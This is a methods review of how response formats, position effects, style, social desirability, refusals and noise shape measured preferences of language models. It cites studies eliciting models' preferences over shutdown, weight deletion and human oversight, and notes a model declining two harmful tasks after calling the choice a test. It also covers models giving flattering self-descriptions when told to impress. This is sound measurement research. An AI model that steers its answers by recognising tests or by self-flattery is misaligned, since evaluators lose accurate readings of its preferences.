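A model with no preference between a new library and an hour of free writing can give both the same rating. In a forced pair it has to choose one, so something other than preference determines the answer. Other biases also depend on the format. A bias toward the first option requires at least two options, and a bias toward respectable answers matters most when one answer is clearly more respectable than the rest.

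### Forced decisions and neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* compared 24 models' abstract value choices with their actions in moral dilemmas, using two response formats. The forced format required models to pick one of two options, and the expanded format also allowed "equal" and "depends". The researchers excluded these neutral answers from the scoring, ranked each model's values once from the abstract pairs and once from the dilemmas, and correlated the two rankings.

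| Abstract pairs | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models gave the new neutral answers in 48% to 100% of their replies to the abstract pairs, depending on the model. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models gave almost only neutral answers, but the Llama models mostly kept choosing an action.

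Dropping the neutral answers may have raised the correlation by removing noise. If a model has no clear priority between two values, a forced answer depends on something else, such as the phrasing of the question, and makes the ranking noisier. But dropping the neutral answers may also have left the easy cases, on which any two measurements would agree.

The design gives some reason to think that noise was the larger problem. The filter applied only to the abstract pairs. The model still had to decide all 3,000 dilemmas, and the correlation covered all 16 values, including those the model had trouble separating. If the researchers had also limited the dilemmas to values with a clear order, agreement would have risen almost automatically. With the filter in place, agreement was also higher in more capable models. Across 16 models with a known score on a general capability index, the correlation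 between capability and agreement was 0.58, compared with −0.2 when both tasks forced a decision. Sixteen models are too few for a precise estimate.

Selection can still distort the ranking, because the researchers ranked the values by their share of wins in the decisive comparisons. Suppose a model prefers the vaccine to the library and the free hour to the lost painting, but gives neutral answers to the other four pairs. The vaccine and the free hour then each have a win rate of 100%, and the library and the painting each have 0%. The free hour ranks above the library, although the model was neutral between them. A Bradley–Terry model with a term for ties would avoid this by treating neutral answers as evidence that two outcomes are close.

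The filter can also leave little data. Each model answered 1,200 abstract questions, made up of 240 ordered pairs in five wordings. About 620 decisions remain if 48% of the answers are neutral, but only 60 remain if 95% are, and each value then appears in just seven or eight of them. A similar shortage probably explains the last row of the table. When the dilemmas also permitted neutral answers, many models made too few decisions to rank the 16 values, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that they act against the values they state.

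The extra answers may also have changed the choices between the original two, as additional options often do. A researcher could check this by scoring the forced version's answers on only the pairs that the model decides in the expanded version. If the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose to 0.7 again, dropping the undecided pairs would by itself explain the improvement.

Answering "depends" is different from being indifferent. Whether privacy should take priority over protection depends on the case, whereas the value of approving a malaria vaccine depends less on the circumstances. Preference studies with concrete outcomes might therefore get fewer neutral answers, although the dilemmas also included concrete details and still got neutral answers.

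The neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* always came last, as options C and D, and their position may matter. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test using questions about social bias with "unknown" as an option. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time when it came later. The average difference was small, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions when only the position of the options changed. Researchers who add a neutral answer should therefore rotate it along with the others.

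### Position in a pair

When a prompt presents a pair of outcomes, a model can favor one position regardless of which outcome is there, and this can reverse the result. This bias can't arise when a prompt presents a single outcome to rate. If the model rates too generously, it presumably does so for every outcome, which leaves their order unchanged.

The effect of order on pairwise choices can be very large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses experiments in which language models chose between texts, such as product descriptions and film summaries. Across 27 runs, the share of trials in which the model picked the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. This share sometimes changed when the same comparison was repeated. GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

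A habit of choosing by position can hide part of a preference even when every pair appears in both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions that included one of its own, the order of the texts decided 72% of the items, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. The model-written text won 63% of all trials, but 83% of the items on which Llama gave the same answer in both orders. The raw figures suggest that Llama favors its own texts about 20 percentage points less than those of other models. Among the items with consistent answers, it favors its own texts two points more. Those items are probably the easier ones, so keeping only them raises the same doubt as dropping neutral answers.

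A researcher can include position in the statistical model instead of dropping answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Each model chose between two tasks, such as alphabetising a shorter or a longer list, and then had to carry out the one it chose. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks in every trial and added a constant for position to the Bradley–Terry model. Several of the language models had large position effects.

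The constant multiplies the weight of the first outcome by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 3, the vaccine has a weight of 8 and the library has a weight of 4. The vaccine then wins with probability 24/28, or 0.86, when it comes first, and 8/20, or 0.40, when it comes second. The average is 0.63, below the 0.67 given by the weights alone. Averaging the two orders therefore removes the advantage of coming first but makes the preference look weaker than it is. The model with a constant recovers the true odds of two to one because it averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities.

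A fixed factor on the odds matters most when two outcomes are close. With the same factor of 3, the vaccine beats the lost painting 96% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, a majority in either order. If a model instead sometimes picks the first option regardless of content, its choices would depend on position even when one outcome is far better. Pairs with an obvious favourite can therefore show which of the two biases a model has.

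A more direct check for position effects is to put the same outcome in both positions. A model with no position effect should then choose each position half the time. Economists call this requirement *reflexivity*. The models tested by Buchanan and Foster did worst on reflexivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Researchers disagree about whether models favor an option because of its position or its letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that models favor the letter A even when the order is random, and other evidence that they favor the last option. According to its review, neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. The usual remedy of presenting the outcomes in both orders works for either cause. If A always labels the first option, swapping the outcomes also swaps their letters, so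 either effect averages out.

If the prompt lists the grades, their order also affects ratings. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed a scale that ran from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and its summary measure barely changed, from 0.570 to 0.584. A stable average can still hide changes in individual answers, as it did for the Korean model. Rating several outcomes in one prompt also reintroduces the position effects of longer lists.

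### Irrelevant features

Pairwise choice may also be more sensitive to style than rating. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with chatbot replies to 80 questions. Four open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged the replies by either comparing two or grading each one from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the losing reply, changing its tone but not its facts or mistakes, and the judges assessed the replies again. The table shows how often the rewritten reply won.

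| Rewritten to be | Pairwise choice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Position does not explain the difference, because the researchers combined the answers from both orders. Tone may not explain all of it. Three different rewrites had almost the same effect, so part of the effect may come from having a strong model rewrite the reply, whatever the tone. A rewrite that kept the original tone would have shown how large that part is. When a question has no single right answer, a clearer or more confident reply may actually be better.

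An experiment by Tripathi and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. They wrote 400 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only whether a reply followed the instructions, so two replies that followed all of them should have tied. Ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Allowing a model to answer "equal" therefore does not guarantee that it will do so when it should, and models that gave neutral answers freely about abstract values might rarely give them in a judging task.

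Ratings may resist irrelevant features because they are coarse. Suppose the library has a utility of 1.39 and a restored park has one of 1.30, and both are rated on the three-point scale with thresholds at 0.35 and 1.04. If a livelier description adds 0.2 to the park's utility, the model's pairwise choice switches from the library to the park, but both outcomes get a 3 before and after the change. The ratings are stable here only because they miss small differences, including real ones. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the grades weighted by their probabilities, which should reveal such differences. The many identical scores therefore suggest that the judges put nearly all their probability on one grade, or that rounding hid the remaining differences.

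Coarseness is only part of the explanation. The researchers also compared a plain reply that followed every instruction with an assertive reply that broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise judges became much less accurate when the assertive reply broke only one or two. Ratings stayed about as accurate as they had been without the assertive tone, so they reflected a real difference in quality and were largely unaffected by the tone.

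Preference tasks make it harder to say which features are irrelevant, because the prompt sets no criterion. Wang and colleagues found that models would rather answer well-written questions than badly written ones, and they count this as a preference. The same tendency would be an error if the models were judging which question is harder. When the options are states of the world, style is part of the description, not the outcome, so it should not affect the choice. A researcher can check this by writing a plain and a vivid description of each outcome and testing all four combinations. If a model chooses the library over the park only when the library's description is more vivid, the choice reveals little about which outcome the model prefers.

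### Socially desirable answers

Language models, like people, tend to describe themselves in flattering terms when they fill in personality questionnaires. Asking for a choice between two statements reduces this bias only if both are equally flattering. If the choice is between a new vaccine and a lost painting, the vaccine is the more flattering answer, so a model may choose it for that reason and not because it prefers it.

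Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, created pairs in which neither answer looks better. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 statements from a Big Five personality questionnaire, from 1 to 9, on how desirable each would be as a description of an adult. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

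An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matching the two statements in each pair as closely as possible on desirability. Their desirability scores differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair contains "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", which both scored 9. An unflattering pair contains "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", which both scored about 1.

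Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people whose trait scores the researchers had chosen, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The models answered in two formats. In one, they rated each of the 60 statements separately on a Likert scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the other, they compared the statements in each pair on a scale from 1 (the left is much more accurate) to 7 (the right is much more accurate).

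Okada and colleagues used an ordered logit for both formats. For ratings, the utility of a statement depends on the person's score on one trait. For pairs, the model uses the difference between the utilities of the two statements. This puts the results on comparable scales, so the researchers could measure how far the instruction to impress moved each trait:

effect = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes

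They counted a change as positive if it was in the desirable direction, meaning lower neuroticism or higher scores on the other four traits.

All 45 combinations of model and trait showed a statistically significant effect with ratings, but only four did with matched pairs. For most models, the average effect was above 0.5 with ratings, a level Okada and colleagues advise researchers to avoid, and typically below 0.5 with pairs. Even with pairs, some models gave noticeably more flattering answers.

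This measure may exaggerate the advantage of pairs because it shrinks when the scores are noisy. An average change of 0.8 gives an effect of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.4, but only 0.5 if it is 1.6. The scores from pairs were probably noisier, since the pairs produced 30 answers per person and the ratings produced 60. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average honest and flattering profiles were also much closer together with pairs. Noise alone does not cause this, although the statistical model does pull scores toward the average when it has fewer answers.

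When the models answered honestly, ratings often recovered the invented people's true trait scores better than matched pairs did. With pairs, the correlation with the true scores still reached 0.5 for most models, which Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. Here too, pairs may have done worse partly because they produced fewer answers. Okada and colleagues recommend ratings when the aim is to recover a profile as accurately as possible and the model has no reason to make itself look good, and matched pairs when it has such a reason. Their experiment explicitly told the models to impress, so it shows how far each format lets a model distort its answers, but not how much models distort them without being told to.

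The method would be difficult to apply to outcomes. The vaccine and the lost painting could never be paired, because the vaccine is so much more respectable to choose. The library might be compared with a restored park, and the lost painting with a flooded road. But if each pair stays within one level of desirability, no chain of comparisons connects the levels, and the utilities cannot go on one scale. Okada and colleagues did not have this problem, because each trait appears in statements at several levels of desirability, which links the pairs. A preference study would need a similar link. For instance, it could describe outcomes by shared attributes, such as the number of people who benefit, and estimate a utility for each attribute.

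Matching would also discard some real preferences. A model may choose the vaccine because it is the respectable answer, because the model prefers it, or both. Matched pairs exclude this comparison, where both explanations predict the same choice, so they cannot show why the model chose the vaccine.

### Free text, enforced answers and refusals

A model can answer in its own words, or software can restrict it to the permitted answers. *Structured output* enforces the restriction by blocking every token that would break a set format and dividing the probability among the remaining tokens. Even a model that would almost certainly have refused must then name an option.

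An informal experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared these two modes on 12 tasks. Five were tasks that Claude Opus 4 had liked in Anthropic's own tests, such as writing a poem about a philosophical idea. Five were harmful requests it had strongly disliked, and the last two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models chose between tasks but didn't have to carry them out. In the free-text mode, another model read each reply and recorded the choice, if there was one. A Bradley–Terry model then gave each task a utility, with "Do nothing" set to zero.

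The same tasks came out as better or worse than doing nothing across both models and both modes, but the sizes of their utilities often differed, in some cases by more than sampling error would explain. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which left few answers and wide margins of error for those tasks. In one reply, Haiku called the choice between two harmful requests a test and declined both.

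The experiment does not show why the sizes differed. Free text lets a model refuse to choose or reason before choosing, and it relies on another model to interpret the reply. A researcher could separate these influences by using structured output throughout and varying whether it includes a field for reasoning and whether it permits "decline" as an answer.

When models do refuse, how researchers handle the refusals can matter more than the answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models write better when good work is rewarded with an outcome they prefer, and found no sign that they do. To measure the preferences, they showed the models each selected pair in both orders and counted each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. Many researchers would have dropped such answers.

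Suppose we ask a model 100 times to choose between the lost painting and a flooded road. It refuses 90 times, picks the painting eight times and the road twice.

| Treatment of refusals | Answers counted | Share for the painting | Utility gap under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Count half a vote for each | 100 | 53% | 0.12 |
| Prevent them with structured output | 100 | About 80% | About 1.39 |

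If the answer is a single letter, dropping refusals and preventing them with structured output give the same expected share for each option, because both results depend only on the relative probabilities of the two letters. The only difference is that structured output produces more answers. If the model reasons first, the two methods can give different shares, because the reasoning in runs that end in a refusal may not resemble the reasoning in the others.

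Counting a refusal as half a vote for each option treats it as indifference. If the model refuses mostly when comparing outcomes it dislikes, this pushes the utilities of those outcomes together, even if the model has a clear order among them. It also makes the result look more certain than it is, because the fit counts 100 answers when the model made only ten choices. Dropping the refusals assumes that the model would have chosen in the same proportions if it had answered every time.

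Dropping refusals can also undo the counterbalancing. A model might pick the vaccine in all ten trials where it is listed first and refuse to choose in all ten where it is listed second. If the refusals are dropped, the vaccine wins 100% of the remaining comparisons, but it was listed first in all of them. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each option, the vaccine's share is 75%. Neither figure is reliable, but half votes keep both orders in the data.

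Both methods discard the fact that the model refused. A model that refuses to choose between two harmful tasks may rank both below doing nothing, which an explicit opt-out would reveal. Researchers can also report how often each outcome led to a refusal and fit the utilities with both methods. If an outcome's rank changes between the two fits, the change comes from the assumption about refusals, not from the model's choices.

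## How can a real disagreement between formats be told from noise?

Suppose a language model prefers the library to the free hour in 60% of trials, both in pairwise choices and in rankings. A researcher who runs ten trials in each format will still get opposite winners about 21% of the time, by chance alone. With many outcomes, the same sampling error lowers the correlation between the utilities estimated from the two formats.

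### How noise lowers a correlation

Each measured utility is a true value plus an error. The errors spread the scores out, but if they are unrelated across the two formats, they don't make the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation therefore shrinks, an effect that statisticians call *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a format's scores that comes from the true values. Researchers can estimate it by correlating two repeats of the same measurement. If ratings have a reliability of 0.60 and pairwise choices have 0.80, the expected correlation between the two formats is only 0.69 (the square root of 0.60 × 0.80), even if the true values are identical. If the observed correlation is 0.50, dividing it by 0.69 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.72, so noise explains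 part of the disagreement but not all of it.

That estimate is rough when there are few outcomes. With 15 outcomes, a 95% confidence interval around 0.50 runs from about 0 to 0.81. This range includes 0.69, so noise alone could still explain the disagreement. The researcher would need about 45 outcomes to exclude 0.69, even if both reliabilities were known exactly.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. If both prompts list the outcomes in the same order, a tendency to favor early items will push both sets of scores in the same direction, and the corrected correlation will be too high, sometimes even above 1. The formula also assumes that the true values in the two formats are related by a straight line. If ratings bunch at the top of the scale, the relationship is curved, and the corrected correlation can stay below 1 even though both formats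 rank the outcomes the same way. For rank correlations, the formula is only approximate.

Without a reliability figure, a low correlation is hard to interpret. Hung compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes, a model that another developer built from the same base weights, and found a correlation of 0.05 between their preferences over 15 outcomes. The later training may have changed the preferences, but noise could also explain the result, because only 37% of Hermes's replies could be scored and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or lower. Hung acknowledges that the design cannot distinguish noise from real disagreement.

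### Repeats, runs and wordings

The reliability of a measurement depends on how a researcher repeats it. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* reports results from several kinds of repetition for a single format, pairwise forced choice. Eight models, at a temperature of zero, each completed five runs of 4,000 comparisons between films from a list of 200. Four of the models also answered three other versions of the question.

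| What differed between the measurements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same comparison, ten times | 96% to 100% of answers matched the majority |
| The run, with its own selection of pairs | Rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.93 |
| "Prefer", "like more" or "closer to your taste" | Rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Any of these against recommending a film to a general audience | Rank correlation of about 0.26 to 0.31 |

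Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a comparison, yet its rankings varied more from run to than those of any other model. This is probably because each run used a different selection of pairs, covering at most a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs of 200 films. The random order of the films within each pair may also have contributed.

What counts as noise depends on what changes between repeated runs. If the researchers had sent Haiku the same prompts twice, the two rankings would have been almost identical, giving a reliability close to 1. The correlation of 0.83 between its actual runs would then look like a real disagreement, even though both runs used the same format and question. To compare two formats, researchers should estimate reliability from repeats that vary everything that differs between the formats by accident, such as the selection of pairs,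 the order and the exact wording.

The three wordings about the model's own preference agreed with one another about as well as separate runs did, so there is little sign that they measure different things. The recommendation wording disagreed with them, but the film study produced only one ranking per model with that wording, so its reliability is unknown. If the other wordings have a reliability of 0.85, noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.30 only if the recommendation ranking had a reliability of about 0.11, which is very unlikely for a ranking based on 4,000 comparisons. The disagreement is probably real, and it makes sense, since a film that a model prefers may not suit a general audience.

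### Why repeated samples are not independent evidence

A hundred answers to one prompt give a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but much less information about its preference, because any effect of the wording is present in all hundred. Suppose the model picks the vaccine over the library 67% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings. The table shows how the same number of calls can give very different precision.

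| Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error of the vaccine's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 points |

Treating the hundred answers in the first row as independent gives an error of about 5 points, a third of the true error. Studies of people have the same problem. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* notes that answers from one respondent are not independent, because someone who barely distinguishes between bad options will probably make the same kind of error repeatedly. Most preference studies of language models have only one respondent per model, so all of a model's answers may share such errors.

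Researchers can check how stable the correlation between formats is by resampling whole prompts. They draw wordings at random from those used, with repeats allowed, and keep all the answers to each wording together. They then refit the utilities, recalculate the correlation, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on the particular wordings. The method needs more than three or four wordings to work well.

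Resampling the outcomes shows whether the result depends on a few of them. If a list of 15 outcomes includes an asteroid impact, every format will probably put it last, and this alone can produce a fairly high correlation. About a third of the resampled lists will leave it out. If the correlation falls sharply in those lists, the formats agree on little besides the asteroid's position.

### One set of utilities with several noise scales

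A researcher can test directly whether one set of utilities fits all the pairwise choices, multi-option choices, rankings and best-worst answers, rather than reducing each format to a list of scores and correlating them. The test has to allow for different amounts of noise in each format. Suppose a full ranking is twice as noisy as a pairwise choice, perhaps because the prompt is longer. If each format's utilities are fitted as if the noise were equal, the pairwise choices will give 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for the four outcomes, and the rankings will give 1.04, 0.69, 0.35 and 0. The rankings make the preferences look half as strong, but doubling their utilities makes the two sets match.

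Choice models express this with a scale parameter. *Examining Preference Heterogeneity in Best-Worst Scaling*, a study of job preferences in Indonesian mining communities, multiplies every difference in utility by a number that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, this number would be 1 for pairs and 0.5 for rankings.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, applied the test to a survey of 198 people in Beijing. The survey asked about travel by car, taxi, public transport and shared vehicle, and presented the choices in four ways. For preference formats, the procedure would be as follows:

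1. Fit separate utilities to each format and add up the log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit.
2. Fit one set of utilities to all the formats together. Fix the scale of one format at 1 and let the fit choose the others.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A large result means that the shared utilities fit much worse than the separate ones.
4. If the shared utilities fit well enough, force all the scales to be equal and test again, to see whether the formats differ in noise.

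To decide what counts as large, the researcher needs the number of *degrees of freedom*, which is how many more parameters the separate fits have. With N outcomes and F formats, each separate fit has N − 1 free utilities, because one can be fixed at zero. The shared fit has N − 1 utilities and F − 1 scales. The difference is

F(N − 1) − (N − 1) − (F − 1) = (F − 1)(N − 2)

For four formats and 15 outcomes, the count is 3 × 13 = 39. If the utilities are the same, the result of step 3 will exceed 54.6 only 5% of the time. The test can include ratings if they are modeled with an ordered logit that has its own thresholds. The count stays the same because the thresholds appear in both the separate and the shared fits.

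Studies of people have produced both outcomes of the test. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between the utilities from their four presentations. But *Two for the price of one* found that preferences differed "even beyond scale" between formats. People in that study were randomly assigned to best-worst questions, ranking, or choosing a best and a second-best option. These studies give no reason to assume either result for a language model.

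The test can fail even when the formats order the outcomes the same way. If the rankings gave utilities of 1.04, 0.90, 0.10 and 0, the order would match the pairwise choices, but no single multiplier would make the utilities match, so the test would fail with enough answers. It would also fail if rankings were noisy only in their lower half, or if the researcher modelled the ranking from the top down when the language model had worked from the bottom up. The separate utilities from step 1 show which outcomes have changed places.

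The threshold of 54.6 also requires independent answers, so repeated samples from a few prompts will make the test fail too often. It is only approximate if the fit uses a prior to handle unanimous answers.

### Predicting answers in another format

Using one format to predict answers in another avoids some of these difficulties and gives a result that is easier to interpret. The researcher fits utilities to each format separately, uses both sets of utilities to predict the same held-out answers in the second format, and compares their accuracy.

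For example, utilities from pairwise choices might predict the favourite in 70% of held-out sets of four, where guessing would get 25%. Whether 70% is good depends on how well utilities fitted to other multi-option answers do. If they get 78%, the pairwise utilities achieve 45 of the 53 percentage points above guessing, and changing the format lowers accuracy by eight points. If they also get only 70%, changing the format doesn't lower accuracy, and the remaining errors come from noise or from a poor statistical model.

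The film study shows why this comparison is needed. With a fifth of the pairs held out at a time, the fitted utilities predicted 69% to 83% of the held-out choices, depending on the model. This was 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy each model's consistency allowed. A cross-format accuracy of 75% would therefore be above one model's within-format accuracy and well below another's.

The comparison is fair only if both fits use about the same amount of information. A thousand rankings contain far more information than a thousand pairwise choices, so the utilities from rankings might predict better only because they are more precise. The researcher should also hold out whole pairs or sets, with all their repeats. Otherwise, the within-format fit is trained on answers to the same questions it is tested on, which makes the other format look worse than it is. Holding out whole wordings as well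 tests whether the utilities apply beyond the prompts used to fit them.

Accuracy doesn't depend on the noise scale, because doubling all the utilities leaves the predicted favourite unchanged. To check predicted probabilities too, the researcher has to estimate the second format's scale from a separate portion of its answers. The errors can also show where the formats diverge. If the pairwise utilities mispredict choices mainly in sets that contain two similar vaccines, the near-duplicates are probably the cause, not a general difference between the formats.

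### How stable preferences can give different answers

Economists have had a similar dispute about people for decades. When people choose between a safe bet and a risky one, they often pick the safe one, but when they put a price on each, many price the risky one higher. Some researchers conclude that stable preferences don't exist, while others conclude that at least one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences with different amounts of noise can also produce this mismatch between choices and prices.

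In their model, each person has one true value for a lottery. When choosing between the lottery and a fixed sum, the person compares the sum with the true value plus some noise. When stating a value, the person reports the true value plus noise of a possibly different size. Suppose the true value is $12 and the fixed sum is $14. If the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations, the person chooses the fixed sum 69% of the time but values the lottery below $14 84% of the time. The preference is the same in both tasks, and choices look less decisive only because they are noisier.

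If preferences are stable and the noise is symmetric, both percentages must fall on the same side of 50%. If the noise only averages zero, any two percentages are possible. For a group of people, symmetric noise is not enough, because those who prefer the lottery may be noisier in one task and those who prefer the fixed sum noisier in the other. Suppose half the group takes the sum in 55% of choices and 95% of valuations, and the other half in 40% and 45%. Each half's percentages are on the same side of 50%, but the group averages, 47.5% and 70%, are not. The rule holds for the group average if the true values are also spread symmetrically and are unrelated to the noise.

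O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated values.

| Test | Earlier experiments that failed | Recent experiments that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both percentages are equal | 67% | 55% |
| Both percentages are on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |

Passing the second test is only weak evidence of stable preferences, because the test is so permissive. For the recent experiments, the researchers also linked each person's choice to that person's valuation, assuming that true values and noise are normally distributed. They combined the experiments into 84 groups that shared a lottery, and in about 80% of these the average preference differed between choices and valuations. But the differences had no consistent direction, so they don't support the usual view that choices make people more cautious.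 They may also partly reflect the assumption of normality, since the stated values were noticeably skewed.

The same analysis contains another form of the attenuation formula. The correlation between choices and valuations, with noise included, was typically 0.31 to 0.42. O'Donoghue and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the correlation between the underlying preferences, because removing noise can only raise it.

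All these data come from people, but the argument about noise also applies to language models. If a model picks the vaccine over the library in 69% of pairwise choices, but rates the vaccine higher 84% of the time when it rates them separately, noise can explain the difference in strength, and both formats may be measuring the same preference. But if the vaccine wins a clear majority of pairwise choices and the library ranks higher in a clear majority of lists, no amount of symmetric noise around a single preference can explain the results.

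A gap between two formats can come from systematic bias, which does not average out as noise does. For example, a model may tend to pick the first option, prefer respectable answers, or shift its choices when an extra option is added. It is reasonable to call the gap noise only after counterbalancing and similar checks have made such explanations unlikely.

The rule about 50% applies most directly to a single individual. Economists can rarely test it that way because few people will answer the same question a hundred times, but researchers can ask a language model that often. With 100 independent answers in each format, 59 for the vaccine in one and 41 in the other would count as a reversal under the test that O'Donoghue and colleagues used. However, fifteen outcomes make 105 pairs, so a few such reversals could occur by chance. Pooling answers across many wordings can also create a reversal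 in the average that no single wording shows, as can happen when pooling answers from a mixed group of people. The researcher should therefore check whether the reversal also appears within individual wordings.

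## Do the formats recover the same ordering?

Studies of models' preferences have reached conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models have coherent preferences. Another group, which offered models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown and free time, found coherent preferences in only 10% of its combinations of model and category, and none at all in 54%. Hung points out that these groups used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody can tell which difference produced the conflict. Hung's study keeps the models and outcomes the same and changes only the instrument.

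### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

The 15 outcomes all concern a model's own situation, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work, free time and memory across conversations. The eight models range from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to older open models such as Llama 3.1 70B. Each model answered every question five times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 11,400 replies.

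- **Forced choice** uses the pairwise prompt of Mazeika and colleagues.
- **Self-prediction** shows a pair of outcomes and asks which one the model is about to choose.
- **The numeric ramp** is a game. The prompt tells the model to collect as many points as possible, but attaches a cost to one of the options. The cost rises in numbered steps, and the score is the step at which the model gives up the points.
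- **The verbal ramp** describes the steps in words.
- **The exchange rate** asks directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

These scores have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. The study can therefore show whether the instruments put the outcomes in a similar order, but not whether one model is more willing overall than another to accept unpleasant outcomes.

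### Dividing up the variance

Hung's method, *generalisability theory*, divides the differences between scores by source. Suppose two models, X and Y, each have a score for the free hour, and a positive score means the model values the hour more than its average outcome. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| | Case 1, forced choice | Case 1, ramp | Case 2, forced choice | Case 2, ramp |
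|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model Y | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In case 1, X values the free hour more than Y does on both instruments, so the difference can be attributed to the models. In case 2, the difference between the models is just as large on each instrument but runs in opposite directions, so it averages to zero. Real data mix the two cases and also include differences that all the models share and variation between repeats.

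| Where the differences come from | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher than others for every model and instrument | 17.9% |
| Instruments order the outcomes differently, in the same way for every model | 29.7% |
| Models order the outcomes differently, in the same way on every instrument (case 1) | 2.7% |
| Models differ in ways that change with the instrument (case 2) | 18.6% |
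| Repeats of the same question differ | 31.1% |

Differences between models' preferences appear only in the third and fourth rows, which together make up 21.3% of the variance. Of that share, 87.6% (calculated before rounding) changes with the instrument.

Some of this could come from having few answers, which makes the scores rough enough to differ between instruments even when the preferences don't. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had the same preferences across all five instruments. The share that appeared to depend on the instrument averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. In the real data, the share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one instrument or model.

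The 87.6% figure is less certain than these checks suggest, because they reuse the same answers and the 2.7% in the third row is a small quantity to estimate from five models and 15 outcomes. A standard approximation based on the published variances gives a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 99%. Even the lower end is about twice the upper limit of the simulations.

### Which instruments agreed

Hung averaged each outcome's score across all eight models to compare the instruments. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numeric ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

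The 0.99 correlation is weak evidence that different formats agree, because both prompts show a pair of outcomes and a model may predict its choice simply by making it. Hung suggests treating the two prompts as one instrument. The correlation does imply that the averaged forced-choice scores contain very little noise, and the 0.86 implies the same for the ramp scores. If the instruments' errors are independent, the attenuation formula implies that noise could lower a perfect correlation between forced choice and the numeric ramp only to about 0.85. With 15 outcomes, the 95% interval around the observed 0.01 runs from about −0.51 to 0.52, so noise is a very unlikely explanation. Averaging across models doesn't explain the result either, because if each model had ordered the outcomes the same way on both instruments, the averages would have matched too.

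The negative correlation is more doubtful. Its interval is about −0.70 to 0.26, and Hung acknowledges that part of the verbal ramp may run in the wrong direction. When an outcome is unpleasant, a model that keeps collecting points longer is more willing to accept it. An attractive outcome such as free time needs the opposite arrangement. The original prompts had no wording for this, so Hung wrote new wording.

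Reversing the whole verbal ramp would not make the instruments agree, however, because its correlation with forced choice would become 0.29 but its correlation with the numeric ramp would become −0.86. A mistake limited to the attractive outcomes is harder to rule out. The correlation of 0.01 does not involve the verbal ramp, so it would stay the same in either case.

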